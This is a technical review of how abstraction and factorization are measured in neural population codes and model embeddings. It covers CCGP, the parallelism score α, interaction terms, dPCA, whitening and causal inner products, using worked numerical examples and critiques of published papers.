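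CCGP for context was also lower on trials in which the monkey made a mistake, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in anterior cingulate. Decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, which in the two prefrontal areas is nearly as much as CCGP. These drops were not significant, but their uncertainty was about three times as large as for CCGP. The data therefore link errors to lower CCGP without showing that decodability was unaffected, and the contrast Bernardi and colleagues draw between geometry and information is weaker than the significance tests suggest. All eight conditions were familiar to the monkeys, so held-out conditions were new only to the decoder.

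"Above chance" is defined here by two null models. The first shuffles the condition labels of each neuron's trials, which destroys almost all structure in the data. The second, the geometric random model, moves the eight mean responses to random positions with the same total variance, and randomly rotates each condition's noise while keeping its shape. A random geometry usually allows decoding but has no systematic abstraction, so it is the more informative comparison for CCGP. Bernardi and colleagues used whichever model gave the wider error bars, which was the geometric model for CCGP and the shuffle for the parallelism score. Repeating the whole analysis on shuffled data also corrects for the upward bias from taking the maximum over pairings.

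"The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex" tests cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score on a network where the variables that should be abstract are known in advance. The network had two hidden layers and learned to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. In the second hidden layer, all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four were decodable, but only the two trained splits scored significantly on both measures.

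### Why the two measures can disagree

The parallelism score depends only on the directions between mean responses. CCGP also depends on the distances between the means, the noise, and the decoder's threshold, so it can be high even when parallelism is moderate. In the invented example, a decoder trained on the red pictures has weights (4, 0, 2) and a threshold of 30. The blue square gives a weighted sum of 36 and the blue circle gives 24, so without noise CCGP for shape is 100 percent, although α is only 0.6.

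The opposite disagreement can arise when the distances between means differ. Suppose the shape vectors are exactly parallel but four times longer in red than in blue. If noise causes 2.3 percent errors in red, the same decoder makes 31 percent errors in blue, because the blue means are so much closer together. The four means form a trapezoid, which Bernardi and colleagues point out can be detected from the other concept, whose two vectors are no longer parallel. Reporting accuracy separately for red-to-blue and blue-to-red transfer would also reveal the problem, while the usual average would partly hide it.

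Noise can hurt generalization more than distance can, because a trained decoder gives less weight to noisy neurons. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in neuron 1 and 0.5 in neuron 3. If the noise is independent across neurons, the best decoder weights each neuron by its mean difference divided by its noise variance, which gives (0.25, 0, 8) after training on red. This decoder relies almost entirely on neuron 3, whose preference for squares reverses in blue. Its error rate is 2 percent in red and 97 percent in blue, although α is still 0.6.

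The threshold is the remaining source of disagreement. If changing the colour also shifts activity along the shape direction, a threshold set on red stimuli can be wrong for blue ones, even if the shape vectors are parallel.

### Predicting transfer errors from alpha

Yang and colleagues derive a formula for transfer that removes the threshold problem. Their probe is the shape vector in red, scaled to length 1. They shift the blue responses so that the midpoint between the blue square and the blue circle is at zero. If *u* is the shape vector in blue, the two blue means are then at *u*/2 and −*u*/2, and their projections onto the probe are |*u*|α/2 and −|*u*|α/2. An error occurs when noise carries a response past zero. If the noise along the probe is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

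$$P(\text{error}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|u|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The ratio |*u*|/2σ describes how well separated the two shapes are in blue.

| α | Error if \|*u*\|/2σ = 1 | Error if \|*u*\|/2σ = 2 | Error if \|*u*\|/2σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
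| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |

An α of 0.5 raises transfer error only a little for a well-separated concept but a lot for a weakly separated one. With a noise standard deviation of 1 each, the invented neurons have a ratio of 2.24, and the probe's error rate is 1.3 percent in red and 9 percent in blue. In a deep network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the measured transfer error stayed close to the formula's prediction throughout training.

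The re-centring step requires data from the new context. If squares and circles are equally common among the blue pictures, the average of unlabelled blue responses gives the midpoint. Otherwise, finding it requires labels. Yang and colleagues liken this kind of transfer to CCGP, but a standard CCGP decoder keeps the threshold from its training. The formula therefore predicts CCGP only if colour does not shift activity along the probe. It also describes a probe built from the difference between means, not one whose weights are adjusted for the noise.

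### Noisy means pull alpha towards zero

Each mean response comes from a limited number of trials, and the remaining noise biases α. On average this noise adds the same amount, η, to the squared lengths of *a* and *k*. The two additions cancel in the numerator of α but not in the denominator, so for orthogonal *a* and *k* the measured value is roughly

$$\alpha_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{|a|^2-|k|^2}{|a|^2+|k|^2+2\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{N\sigma^2}{4T}$$

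for *N* neurons with noise variance σ² and *T* trials per condition. Take 100 neurons with a noise variance of 1, |*a*|² = 4 and no interaction. The true α is 1, but the measured value is about 0.44 with 10 trials per condition and 0.89 with 100. Two areas with the same geometry can thus differ in α because one has noisier neurons or fewer trials.

A split-half correction removes most of this bias. It divides the trials of each condition into two halves and computes the shape vector in each half. The cosine between the two estimates of the red vector measures that vector's reliability, and the blue vector's reliability is measured the same way. The corrected value is the cosine between the red and blue vectors divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. All three cosines must use the same number of trials, because dividing an α from all the trials by reliabilities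 from half of them overcorrects. The corrected value can exceed 1, and it is too unstable to use if the reliabilities are near zero.

### Orthogonal axes for a single concept

In work on factorization, "orthogonal" describes the axes of two different concepts. It can also describe the axes of one concept in two contexts, where it means that α is 0, a complete lack of abstraction. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023 preprint; journal version in *Nature Neuroscience*, 2024) uses the word in this second sense.

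They analysed 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas of macaques choosing between two gambles, which appeared one after the other on opposite sides of a screen. The concept is the value of the gamble on the screen, and the context is its side. In all five areas, the correlation between the left and right value axes was lower than noise alone would explain, according to their test. It was also above zero in every area except posterior cingulate cortex. The axes are called "semi-orthogonal" because the value axis turns with the side, but not by a full 90 degrees.

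The interaction that causes this turn may be useful. Let *s* be +1 for high value and *c* be +1 for the left side, and suppose that the response to two gambles is the sum of the responses to each. High value on the left with low value on the right then gives 2*m* + 2*k*. Swapping the values gives 2*m* − 2*k*. Without an interaction the two situations produce identical activity, and no readout could tell which value belongs to which side. Johnston and colleagues call mistakes of this kind misbinding errors. In their theory, misbinding depends only on the size of the interaction relative to the noise, while generalization from one side to the other gets worse as the interaction grows. An example with |*a*| = 3, a noise standard deviation of 1, and *k* orthogonal to *a* shows how the two trade off:

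| Length of *k* | α | Generalization error | Misbinding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 8.3% | below 0.01% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | below 0.01% |

A small interaction removes most misbinding and reduces generalization only slightly. Their expression for generalization error reduces to the probe-transfer formula above. It needs no re-centring because their model assumes orthogonal axes for value and side. The model is therefore factorized in its average axes for value and side, but its value axes on the two sides can be at any angle from parallel to perpendicular. Decoders trained on one side and tested on the other made errors at almost exactly the predicted rates.

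The evidence that the axes turn is stronger in some areas than in others. Johnston and colleagues estimated the correlation expected for parallel axes by comparing repeated resamples of the same trials. These resamples share some of their noise, so the estimate is probably too high, and even parallel axes could have a correlation below it. A second analysis avoids this problem by using a cross-validated distance, in which noise cancels on average. In that analysis, the interaction was significant in four areas but not in the ventral striatum, where the apparent turn may therefore be an artefact of the first method. When the monkeys chose the worse gamble, activity in orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex shifted towards the misbound pattern. This link to behaviour is tentative because the analysis used 12 recording sessions, only two of them from posterior cingulate.

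Whether a concept is found to be abstract depends on which contexts are compared. Johnston and colleagues found no significant interaction between value and whether a gamble came first or second. But while the second gamble was on the screen, its value axis was orthogonal to the axis for the remembered value of the first. If value is treated as a single concept, it is therefore not abstract across present and remembered gambles. If the two values are treated as separate concepts, which is reasonable because the population holds both at once and they vary independently, the same orthogonality is factorization. The same choice arises in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, where the positions of a player, their prey and a predator can be treated as one concept in three contexts or as three concepts.

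## When factorization implies abstraction

A code is abstract if it is factorized in every context, meaning that every shape vector is orthogonal to every colour vector. A top averaged factorization score is a weaker condition, and a code can meet it without being abstract. Both results follow from the expansion into *m*, *a*, *b* and *k*.

### The interaction lies in both subspaces

The shape vector is 2(*a* + *k*) in red and 2(*a* − *k*) in blue, so the two differ by 4*k*. The colour vector is 2(*b* + *k*) among squares and 2(*b* − *k*) among circles, and these also differ by 4*k*:

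$$2(a+k)-2(a-k) \;=\; 4k \;=\; 2(b+k)-2(b-k)$$

The left side is a difference between shape vectors, so 4*k* lies in the shape subspace, as long as that subspace includes the shape changes in both colours. The right side is a difference between colour vectors, so 4*k* also lies in the colour subspace. If every shape vector is orthogonal to every colour vector, 4*k* is orthogonal to itself. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to itself, so *k* = 0. Both shape vectors then equal 2*a*, so α is 1 for shape. By the same argument, α is 1 for colour.

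Geometrically, the four mean responses are the corners of a quadrilateral whose edges are the concept vectors. Each shape vector meets each colour vector at exactly one corner, so factorization in every context means that all four angles are right angles. The angles of a quadrilateral that doesn't lie flat add up to less than 360 degrees, so one with four right angles must be a flat rectangle, with parallel opposite sides. In the three invented neurons, each angle is about 72 degrees, and the four add up to 286.

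The angles at all four corners matter. With *a* = (1, 1, 0), *b* = (1, 0, 1) and *k* = (1, 0, 0), three of the four angles are right angles, but α for shape is only 0.45. Measuring the angle between the effects of shape and colour from a single starting picture can therefore give a perfect result even when the code is far from abstract.

The proof only requires the shape and colour subspaces to have no direction in common, so that any vector lying in both must be zero. This condition is enough to make the code abstract. Orthogonality guarantees it, but two subspaces that meet at 30 degrees also satisfy it.

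### More values and more concepts

The argument extends to any number of shapes and colours. Write *r*(*s*, *c*) for the mean response to shape *s* in colour *c*, and take any two shapes and any two colours. Rearranging the four responses gives

$$[r(s,c)-r(s',c)]-[r(s,c')-r(s',c')] \;=\; [r(s,c)-r(s,c')]-[r(s',c)-r(s',c')]$$

The left side lies in the shape subspace and the right side in the colour subspace. If the subspaces share only the zero vector, both sides are zero, so the change from *s*′ to *s* is the same vector in both colours. This holds for every choice of shapes and colours, so the whole code is additive.

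With a third concept, such as position, comparing the subspaces in pairs is enough. If the shape subspace shares no direction with either the colour subspace or the position subspace, changing colour or position alone cannot alter a shape vector. Changing one concept at a time can turn any context into any other, so the shape vector is the same in every context.

None of this restricts the layout inside the shape subspace. Suppose the concept is the angle of a rotated object, and the code places the angles around a circle in a separate plane. The change from 0 to 90 degrees is perpendicular to the change from 90 to 180. But each change has the same direction whatever the object's colour, so α, which compares the same change across contexts, is 1. By the definitions in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, this code is disentangled but not abstract, because it does not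 represent the angle linearly.

The proof also suggests a test based on counting dimensions. If two subspaces share no direction, their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. *Transformers learn factored representations* uses such a test, comparing the sum of the factors' effective dimensionalities with the effective dimensionality of their union. In the three invented neurons, shape and colour each move activity in two dimensions but together span only three, so they share one, the axis of neuron 3. The test works only if each subspace includes the changes in every context. Using only the shape vector in red and the colour vector among squares would give one dimension each and two in total, so the test would miss the interaction.

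### Codes that are nearly factorized

Measured codes are never perfectly factorized, so a useful result has to cover scores below 1. Let *F* be the share of the variance due to shape that lies outside the full colour subspace, the one spanned by the colour changes of both shapes. The variance due to shape is |*a* + *k*|² in red and |*a* − *k*|² in blue, which average to |*a*|² + |*k*|². The full colour subspace contains *k*, so all of |*k*|² lies inside it and at most |*a*|² lies outside:

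$$F \;\le\; \frac{|a|^2}{|a|^2+|k|^2}$$

If *F* is at least 0.5, *a* is at least as long as *k*, so the numerator of α, |*a*|² − |*k*|², is not negative. The denominator is the product of the lengths of *a* + *k* and *a* − *k*. A product of two numbers never exceeds the average of their squares, which here is |*a*|² + |*k*|². Therefore

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{|a|^2-|k|^2}{|a|^2+|k|^2} \;=\; \frac{2|a|^2}{|a|^2+|k|^2}-1 \;\ge\; 2F-1$$

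| *F* | Lowest possible α | Largest angle between the shape vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 11° |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 26° |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 37° |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 53° |
| 0.5 | 0 | 90° |

The bound can't be improved, because α equals 2*F* − 1 whenever *a* is orthogonal to both *b* and *k*. A low *F* does not imply a low α, since an additive code whose shape and colour axes coincide has an *F* of 0 and an α of 1.

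With two shapes and more than two colours, the average α over pairs of colours can be somewhat higher for the same *F*. If the shape vectors all have the same length and there are *C* colours, the average is at least 1 − (1 − *F*)*C*/(*C* − 1). An *F* of 0.9 then guarantees an average of at least 0.8 for two colours and 0.89 for ten. Individual pairs can still fall below the average.

The guarantee depends on using the whole colour subspace, and a variance cut-off can remove part of it. Suppose *a*, *b* and *k* are orthogonal, *a* and *k* are equally long, and |*b*|² is ten times |*k*|². The direction *b* accounts for 91 percent of the variance due to colour. PCA with a 90 percent cut-off therefore keeps *b* and drops *k*, so the score is 1 although α is 0. Such a cut-off can discard a larger interaction when the average effect of colour is stronger.

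If every direction is kept in a noisy recording, noise adds directions to the colour subspace until it fills most of the space, and *F* falls towards zero regardless of the code. *F* is therefore most useful for artificial networks without noise. For neurons, estimating the length of *k* directly is better.

### What the averaged score misses

The averaged factorization score uses *b* as the only colour direction, so it is 1 for shape whenever *a* and *k* are both orthogonal to *b*, however long *k* is.

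The clearest counterexample has one neuron for each picture:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The four responses are mutually orthogonal and equally long. The shape vector is (4, 0, −4, 0) in red and (0, 4, 0, −4) in blue. No neuron has a nonzero entry in both vectors, so their cosine is 0. Averaging over shape gives (2, 0, 2, 0) for red and (0, 2, 0, 2) for blue, which differ by (2, −2, 2, −2). The dot product of this colour direction with each shape vector is 0, so the averaged factorization score for shape is 1. The same calculations for colour give a score of 1 and an α of 0.

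This code is a lookup table that stores each picture separately, so the change in response from circle to square in red cannot be used to predict the change in blue. The four responses are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the shape vector and colour vector that meet at any corner form a 60-degree angle. A large population that responds to each picture with an unrelated random pattern has nearly the same geometry, because random patterns in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

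In this code, *a*, *b* and *k* all have length 2 and are orthogonal. Shape has a variance of 8, and half of it lies along *k*, so *F* is 0.5. For shape in the three invented neurons, *k* is half as long as *a*, which gives an *F* of 4/5. The table compares these codes with two others in which *a*, *b* and *k* are also orthogonal:

| Code | Averaged factorization score for shape | *F* for shape | α for shape |
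|---|---|---|---|
| Square or rectangle, *k* = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three invented neurons, \|*k*\| = \|*a*\|/2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| One neuron per picture, \|*k*\| = \|*a*\| | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong interaction, \|*k*\| = 2\|*a*\| | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

A perfect averaged score can therefore occur with almost any α, including a negative one. Shuffling the picture labels doesn't reveal the problem in this small design, because relabelling the four pictures only exchanges the roles of *a*, *b* and *k*. If all three are nonzero and orthogonal, every labelling scores 1.

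The covariance-based score can detect the interaction if one computes the covariance matrices before averaging. A score of exactly 1 then requires factorization in every context, but scores below 1 guarantee much less than *F* does. The three invented neurons score 0.83 this way for both concepts, although α is 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour.

Averaging can also hide the interaction at a later step. Suppose one computes the cosine between each shape vector and each colour vector directly, without using subspaces. For the three invented neurons, the four cosines are 0.32, −0.32, −0.32 and 0.32, which average to 0. Averaging the absolute or squared values avoids this cancellation.

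Difference vectors for different concepts can be nearly perpendicular even when those for a single concept are only moderately aligned. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures both similarities in pretrained vision models. The average similarity across concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized encoder. Within a concept, it was about 0.53 to 0.55. These averages cannot be converted into *F*, so they don't test the bound, but they are a reason not to infer one similarity from the other.

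### A model in which the averaged score never moves

The theory of Yang and colleagues, in which *a*, *b* and *k* are always orthogonal, contains a family of counterexamples. The orthogonality follows from an assumption they call two-factor symmetry, under which swapping the labels "square" and "circle" throughout, or "red" and "blue", does not change the dot products between responses.

Swapping "square" and "circle" changes the sign of *s*, which turns *a* into −*a* and *k* into −*k* and leaves *b* unchanged. By symmetry, *a*·*b* and *k*·*b* must each equal their own negatives, so both are zero. Swapping "red" and "blue" turns *b* into −*b* and *k* into −*k* and leaves *a* unchanged, so *a*·*k* is zero as well. All three vectors are therefore orthogonal to each other, and the averaged factorization score is 1 for both concepts as long as neither *a* nor *b* is zero.

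Alpha can still vary. For example, Yang and colleagues used synthetic inputs with a shape component of length 1, a colour component of length 0.7 and an interaction of length 0.6, all orthogonal. Here α is 0.47 for shape and 0.15 for colour, although both averaged scores are 1. In their solvable model, training changes α by changing the relative lengths of *a* and *k*, but the vectors stay orthogonal.

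The appendix's restatement of the claim about full factorization is therefore false in the paper's own model if "factorized" refers to the averaged score, but it holds exactly if "factorized" refers to *F*, because *a* is orthogonal to both *b* and *k* and α equals 2*F* − 1 throughout training. The paper's trained networks and brain recordings may not have this symmetry, so their averaged scores can differ from 1.

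### What the original sentence can mean

Lindsey and Issa have a good reply to the counterexamples. They never present their score as a measure of abstraction, and they say it requires no particular geometry, parallel or otherwise, inside a subspace. Their claim is also a theorem if "fully" means "in every context", which is a reasonable reading.

Under that reading, their remark about geometry covers a nonlinear layout inside a subspace, such as the circle of angles described above, but not a lack of parallelism between contexts. If viewpoint moves activity in one direction for cars and in another for faces, the difference between the two directions is an interaction, and it lies in both the viewpoint subspace and the object subspace. Their score permits this interaction, but factorization in every context does not.

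One could also defend the claim by calling a code abstract whenever a single readout works in every context, but this definition includes codes that fail the cross-condition test of Bernardi and colleagues, whom Lindsey and Issa cite for the concept of abstraction. The code with one neuron per picture is an example. A readout with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 4 for both squares and −4 for both circles, so it reads shape correctly in either colour, but finding these weights takes examples in both colours. A decoder trained on the red pictures alone has weights proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and gives 0 for both blue pictures, so it cannot tell the square from the circle.

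Some parameters also have no values that match across contexts. Lindsey and Issa want their definition to cover generative factors that are "multidimensional and context dependent", such as object pose, one of their examples. It isn't obvious which rotation of a chair corresponds to a given rotation of a face. Without such a correspondence α is undefined, while their score, which only compares subspaces, still makes sense. This is an advantage, but it also means that their score measures a different property from α.

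So the sentence is defensible for an ideal code, but it does not justify inferring abstraction from a high averaged factorization score, which is the inference readers are most likely to draw.

### Measuring the interaction directly

Since everything depends on *k*, the most direct check is to estimate it. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, dPCA, that begins with the decomposition needed here. As in a two-way analysis of variance, it splits each neuron's activity into a part common to all conditions, a part that depends on the stimulus, a part that depends on the animal's decision, an interaction between stimulus and decision, and noise. dPCA then finds readout axes for each part, but measuring *k* requires only the averages.

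For one neuron, the interaction in a given condition is the mean response in that condition, minus the mean for that shape, minus the mean for that colour, plus the overall mean. For neuron 3 and the red square, this is 6 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 1. The variance of the interaction is the sum of the squared interactions over neurons, averaged over conditions, which is |*k*|² in the two-by-two design. The shape means give |*a*|² in the same way. Let κ be the interaction's share of the total variance due to shape, |*k*|²/(|*a*|² + |*k*|²). If κ is at most 0.5, α is at least 1 − 2κ. This bound does not involve a subspace or a cut-off.

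Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to four sets of recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and rats. Their method does not force the axes of different task variables to be orthogonal, but most were nearly so. Of 277 pairs of axes for different variables, 38 were significantly non-orthogonal. Interactions between variables could still be large when the axes were nearly orthogonal. In one experiment, rats smelled one of two odours and went to a water port on the left or right, and the interaction between odour and choice was by far the largest condition-dependent part of the activity in their orbitofrontal cortex.

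This interaction arises because each odour was paired with one port, so reward depended on the combination of odour and choice. Changing the odour turned a correct left choice into an error, and an error on the right into a correct choice. α is negative whenever *k* is longer than *a*, so over the whole trial the effect of odour on the population tended to reverse with the choice. The code was therefore the opposite of abstract for odour, even though the axes in these recordings were mostly close to perpendicular.

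The result depends on the choice of variables. If reward is the concept and choice is the context, the old interaction becomes the main effect of reward, and the old effect of odour becomes the new interaction. Since the old interaction was larger, α for reward is positive in the same data. Kobak and colleagues likewise found that strong interaction components in one of the monkey experiments were "stimulus components in disguise", because the location of a second stimulus depended on the first stimulus and the type of trial. A large *k* may correspond to a variable the animal cares about, which is worth checking before treating it as a failure of abstraction.

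Large interactions also occur elsewhere. *Distractibility and impulsivity neural states are distinct from selective attention* reports a dPCA of multi-unit activity in which attention accounted for 53 percent of the explained variance, the upcoming detection of a target for 19 percent, and their interaction for 23 percent, so the interaction was larger than the main effect of detection. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* applies the same kind of decomposition to human recordings, with gesture and hand condition as the variables.

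Noise in the condition means inflates the estimate of *k*, especially when the concepts have many values. Kobak and colleagues estimate the total noise variance in the means and divide it among the parts in proportion to their degrees of freedom. At a single time point, these are *S* − 1 for *S* shapes, *C* − 1 for *C* colours and (*S* − 1)(*C* − 1) for the interaction. In a two-by-two design, each part receives a third of the noise. With ten shapes and ten colours, the interaction receives 82 percent, so an additive code can appear to have a large *k*. One can subtract the estimated noise, or compute *k* separately from two halves of the trials and take the dot product of the two estimates, so that independent noise cancels on average.

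Unequal numbers of trials across conditions mix the parts, as they do for class centroids. Averaging the trials within each condition and then weighting all conditions equally prevents this.

Missing conditions are harder to deal with, because the interaction is undefined if one of the four responses is absent. In a second odour experiment, the rats made almost no errors with pure odours, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave those conditions out. They mention that one could fill such gaps with a linear model that adds an effect of the stimulus to an effect of the decision. That may be reasonable for visualizing the data, but it would bias this check, because the model has no interaction term and so assumes the additivity being tested.

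The images that Lindsey and Issa used for artificial networks have gaps of this kind. Only one parameter changes at a time, so the set includes the original scene, the scene with a new pose and the scene with a new background, but not the scene with both. Estimating *k* for pose and background would require the missing image for each scene, which is easy to generate because the scenes are synthetic.

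## When abstraction comes without factorization, and what that costs

An interaction of zero makes a code abstract for both concepts but doesn't fix the angle between *a* and *b*. So abstraction doesn't imply factorization, whichever definition of factorization one uses.

### Parallelograms and trapezoids

If *k* is zero and *a* and *b* are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, both shape vectors equal 2*a* and both colour vectors equal 2*b*. So α is 1 for each concept, and the four means form a parallelogram. The factorization score, 1 − cos² 60°, is only 0.75. If the angle were 10 degrees, the score would be 0.03 and α would still be 1.

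One concept can also be abstract when the other is not. With *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *k* = (0.5, 0), the shape vectors are (3, 0) in red and (1, 0) in blue, so α for shape is 1. The colour vectors are (1, 2) among squares and (−1, 2) among circles, so α for colour is 3/5 = 0.6. The four means form a trapezoid with the shape vectors as its parallel sides. The two colour vectors span the whole plane, so all the variance due to shape lies inside the colour subspace. *F* for shape is therefore 0, even though shape is perfectly abstract.

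If both concepts have an α of 1, the code is usually additive. Two shape vectors with the same direction satisfy *a* + *k* = *t*(*a* − *k*) for some positive *t*, which gives

$$k = \frac{t-1}{t+1}\,a$$

So *k* lies on the line through *a* and, by the same argument, on the line through *b*. If *a* and *b* are independent (neither is a multiple of the other), these lines meet only at zero, so *k* = 0.

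The exception is a code in which every change lies on one line. Suppose a single neuron fires at 11 for the red square, 5 for the blue square, 3 for the red circle and 1 for the blue circle. The shape vectors are 8 and 4 and the colour vectors are 6 and 2, all positive, so α is 1 for both concepts. But no threshold on this neuron separates red (11 and 3) from blue (5 and 1), so a perfect α does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover the concept.

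| Code | α for shape | α for colour | Averaged factorization score for shape | *F* for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram, 60° | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trapezoid | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| All changes on one line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Linear maps preserve exact parallelism but not right angles

Every invertible linear map preserves an α of 1, but it may not preserve right angles. If an invertible matrix *T* multiplies every response, the dot product of two vectors *u* and *v* becomes *u*ᵀ*T*ᵀ*Tv*, which can differ from *u*ᵀ*v* unless *T* is a rotation or a reflection. For example, the matrix that keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.87) turns a square into the 60-degree parallelogram. Every parallelogram with nonzero area is the image of a square under such a map, so no property that all invertible linear maps preserve can distinguish a square from another such parallelogram.

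Whether two subspaces share a direction, which is all that the proof in the previous section needed to know, does survive these maps.

In a network without noise, a later layer can absorb *T* into its weights, so the angle between *a* and *b* doesn't limit what that layer could compute. The angle matters when noise, a penalty on large weights or a shortage of training examples makes some directions harder to read out than others. Whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore depends on the coordinates. For a noisy readout, a sensible choice is coordinates in which the noise is equally strong in every direction.

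### What whitening does to a small interaction

Whitening is a common way to remove slants. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, so that the data have a variance of 1 in every direction they occupy. For four equally weighted mean responses,

$$\Sigma = aa^{\top} + bb^{\top} + kk^{\top}$$

When *k* = 0 and *a* and *b* are independent, whitening makes *a* and *b* orthogonal and equally long, so it turns any parallelogram into a square.

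If *a*, *b* and *k* are independent, whitening makes all three orthogonal with length 1, however short *k* was. Suppose they start out orthogonal with lengths 1, 1 and 0.1. The interaction then has 1 percent as much variance as shape, and α is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98. Whitening leaves *a* and *b* unchanged and stretches *k* tenfold, so α falls to 0. The whitened code has the same geometry as the code with one neuron per picture, with a perfect averaged factorization score and no abstraction.

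Measured means always contain noise, so the estimated *k* is almost never exactly zero. Whitening four measured means with their own covariance therefore produces this geometry from practically any recording of three or more neurons, and the resulting scores contain no information about the code. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, found a similar problem in published work on image and text embeddings, where an apparent agreement between measured and theoretical statistics was an algebraic identity that holds for any data whitened with their own covariance. For their own tests, they estimated the whitening on one half of the data and applied it to the other.

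They also measured how whitening redistributes variance in image encoders. Before whitening, the leading directions accounted for 66 to 69 percent of the embeddings' squared length. Afterwards they accounted for 9 to 27 percent, which matches their share of the dimensions (about 95 of 768 in CLIP ViT-L/14, for example). They didn't measure interactions between concepts, but whitening would also amplify an interaction confined to low-variance directions.

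Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ before whitening limits the stretching. With a constant of 0.1, α in the example with a short *k* falls only from 0.98 to 0.82, rather than to 0. Whitening with the same constant still widens the parallelogram's 60-degree angle to 87 degrees, which removes most of the slant.

Magnifying weak directions can be justified. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* whitens embeddings before testing how well a sum of one vector per concept reconstructs them, because a few dominant directions could otherwise make the score trivially high. In the example with a short *k*, the additive part accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance before whitening and 67 percent after. The whitened score is a stricter test of additivity but is more sensitive to noise in weak directions.

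### An inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal

In language models, even the angle between two concepts depends on the choice of coordinates, because training determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map. If we apply such a map to the word vectors and the inverse of its transpose to the vectors that represent the text so far, every word's probability stays the same.

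Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change in both ways at once. They replace the dot product with a causal inner product, *u*ᵀ*Mv*, with *M* chosen so that the result is zero whenever *u* and *v* represent separable concepts.

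Finding *M* directly would require the vectors of many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept does little to predict its value on a separable one. For example, a random French word is about as likely to refer to a woman as a random English word. This assumption narrows the choice of *M* but leaves one free number per dimension, and they say they have no principle for choosing them. Setting them all to 1 makes *M* the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, so the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product after whitening the vocabulary.

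For any set of linearly independent concept vectors, some inner product makes them all orthogonal. Orthogonality is therefore informative only if one chooses the inner product without using those concepts. Park and colleagues did this by basing theirs on the vocabulary's covariance. They estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 4,096-dimensional representations. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, but groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, were not.

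The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers, but word frequency overlapped with many other concepts until they whitened the vocabulary. In the smaller model Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the concepts' meaning, while the causal one still made separable concepts nearly orthogonal. An angle measured with the ordinary dot product in one model therefore does not reliably predict the angle in another.

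### Orthogonality for unrelated reasons

Whitening can also make concepts orthogonal for reasons unrelated to their meanings. If a vocabulary had no more words than the model has dimensions, and the word vectors were independent, whitening would make all the words equally distant from each other. The difference between any two words would then be perpendicular to the difference between any two others. The four whitened means above are a small example.

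Real vocabularies are much larger than that. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. But unrelated directions in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal by chance, and their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection to work that builds on the causal inner product in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Their main target is *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), which assigns a vector to each category, such as "animal" or "mammal", and predicts that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is perpendicular to the category's own vector. Their earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to emotions and to nonsense categories, one of which contained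 "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The same kind of orthogonality appeared for the nonsense categories and for joy and sadness, which the post argues should point in opposite directions.

The emotion example is the weaker objection. A vector for joy separates joyful words from all other words, not just sad ones, and a text about feelings can make both joyful and sad words more likely. The nonsense categories are a stronger objection because no semantic relation can explain their orthogonality.

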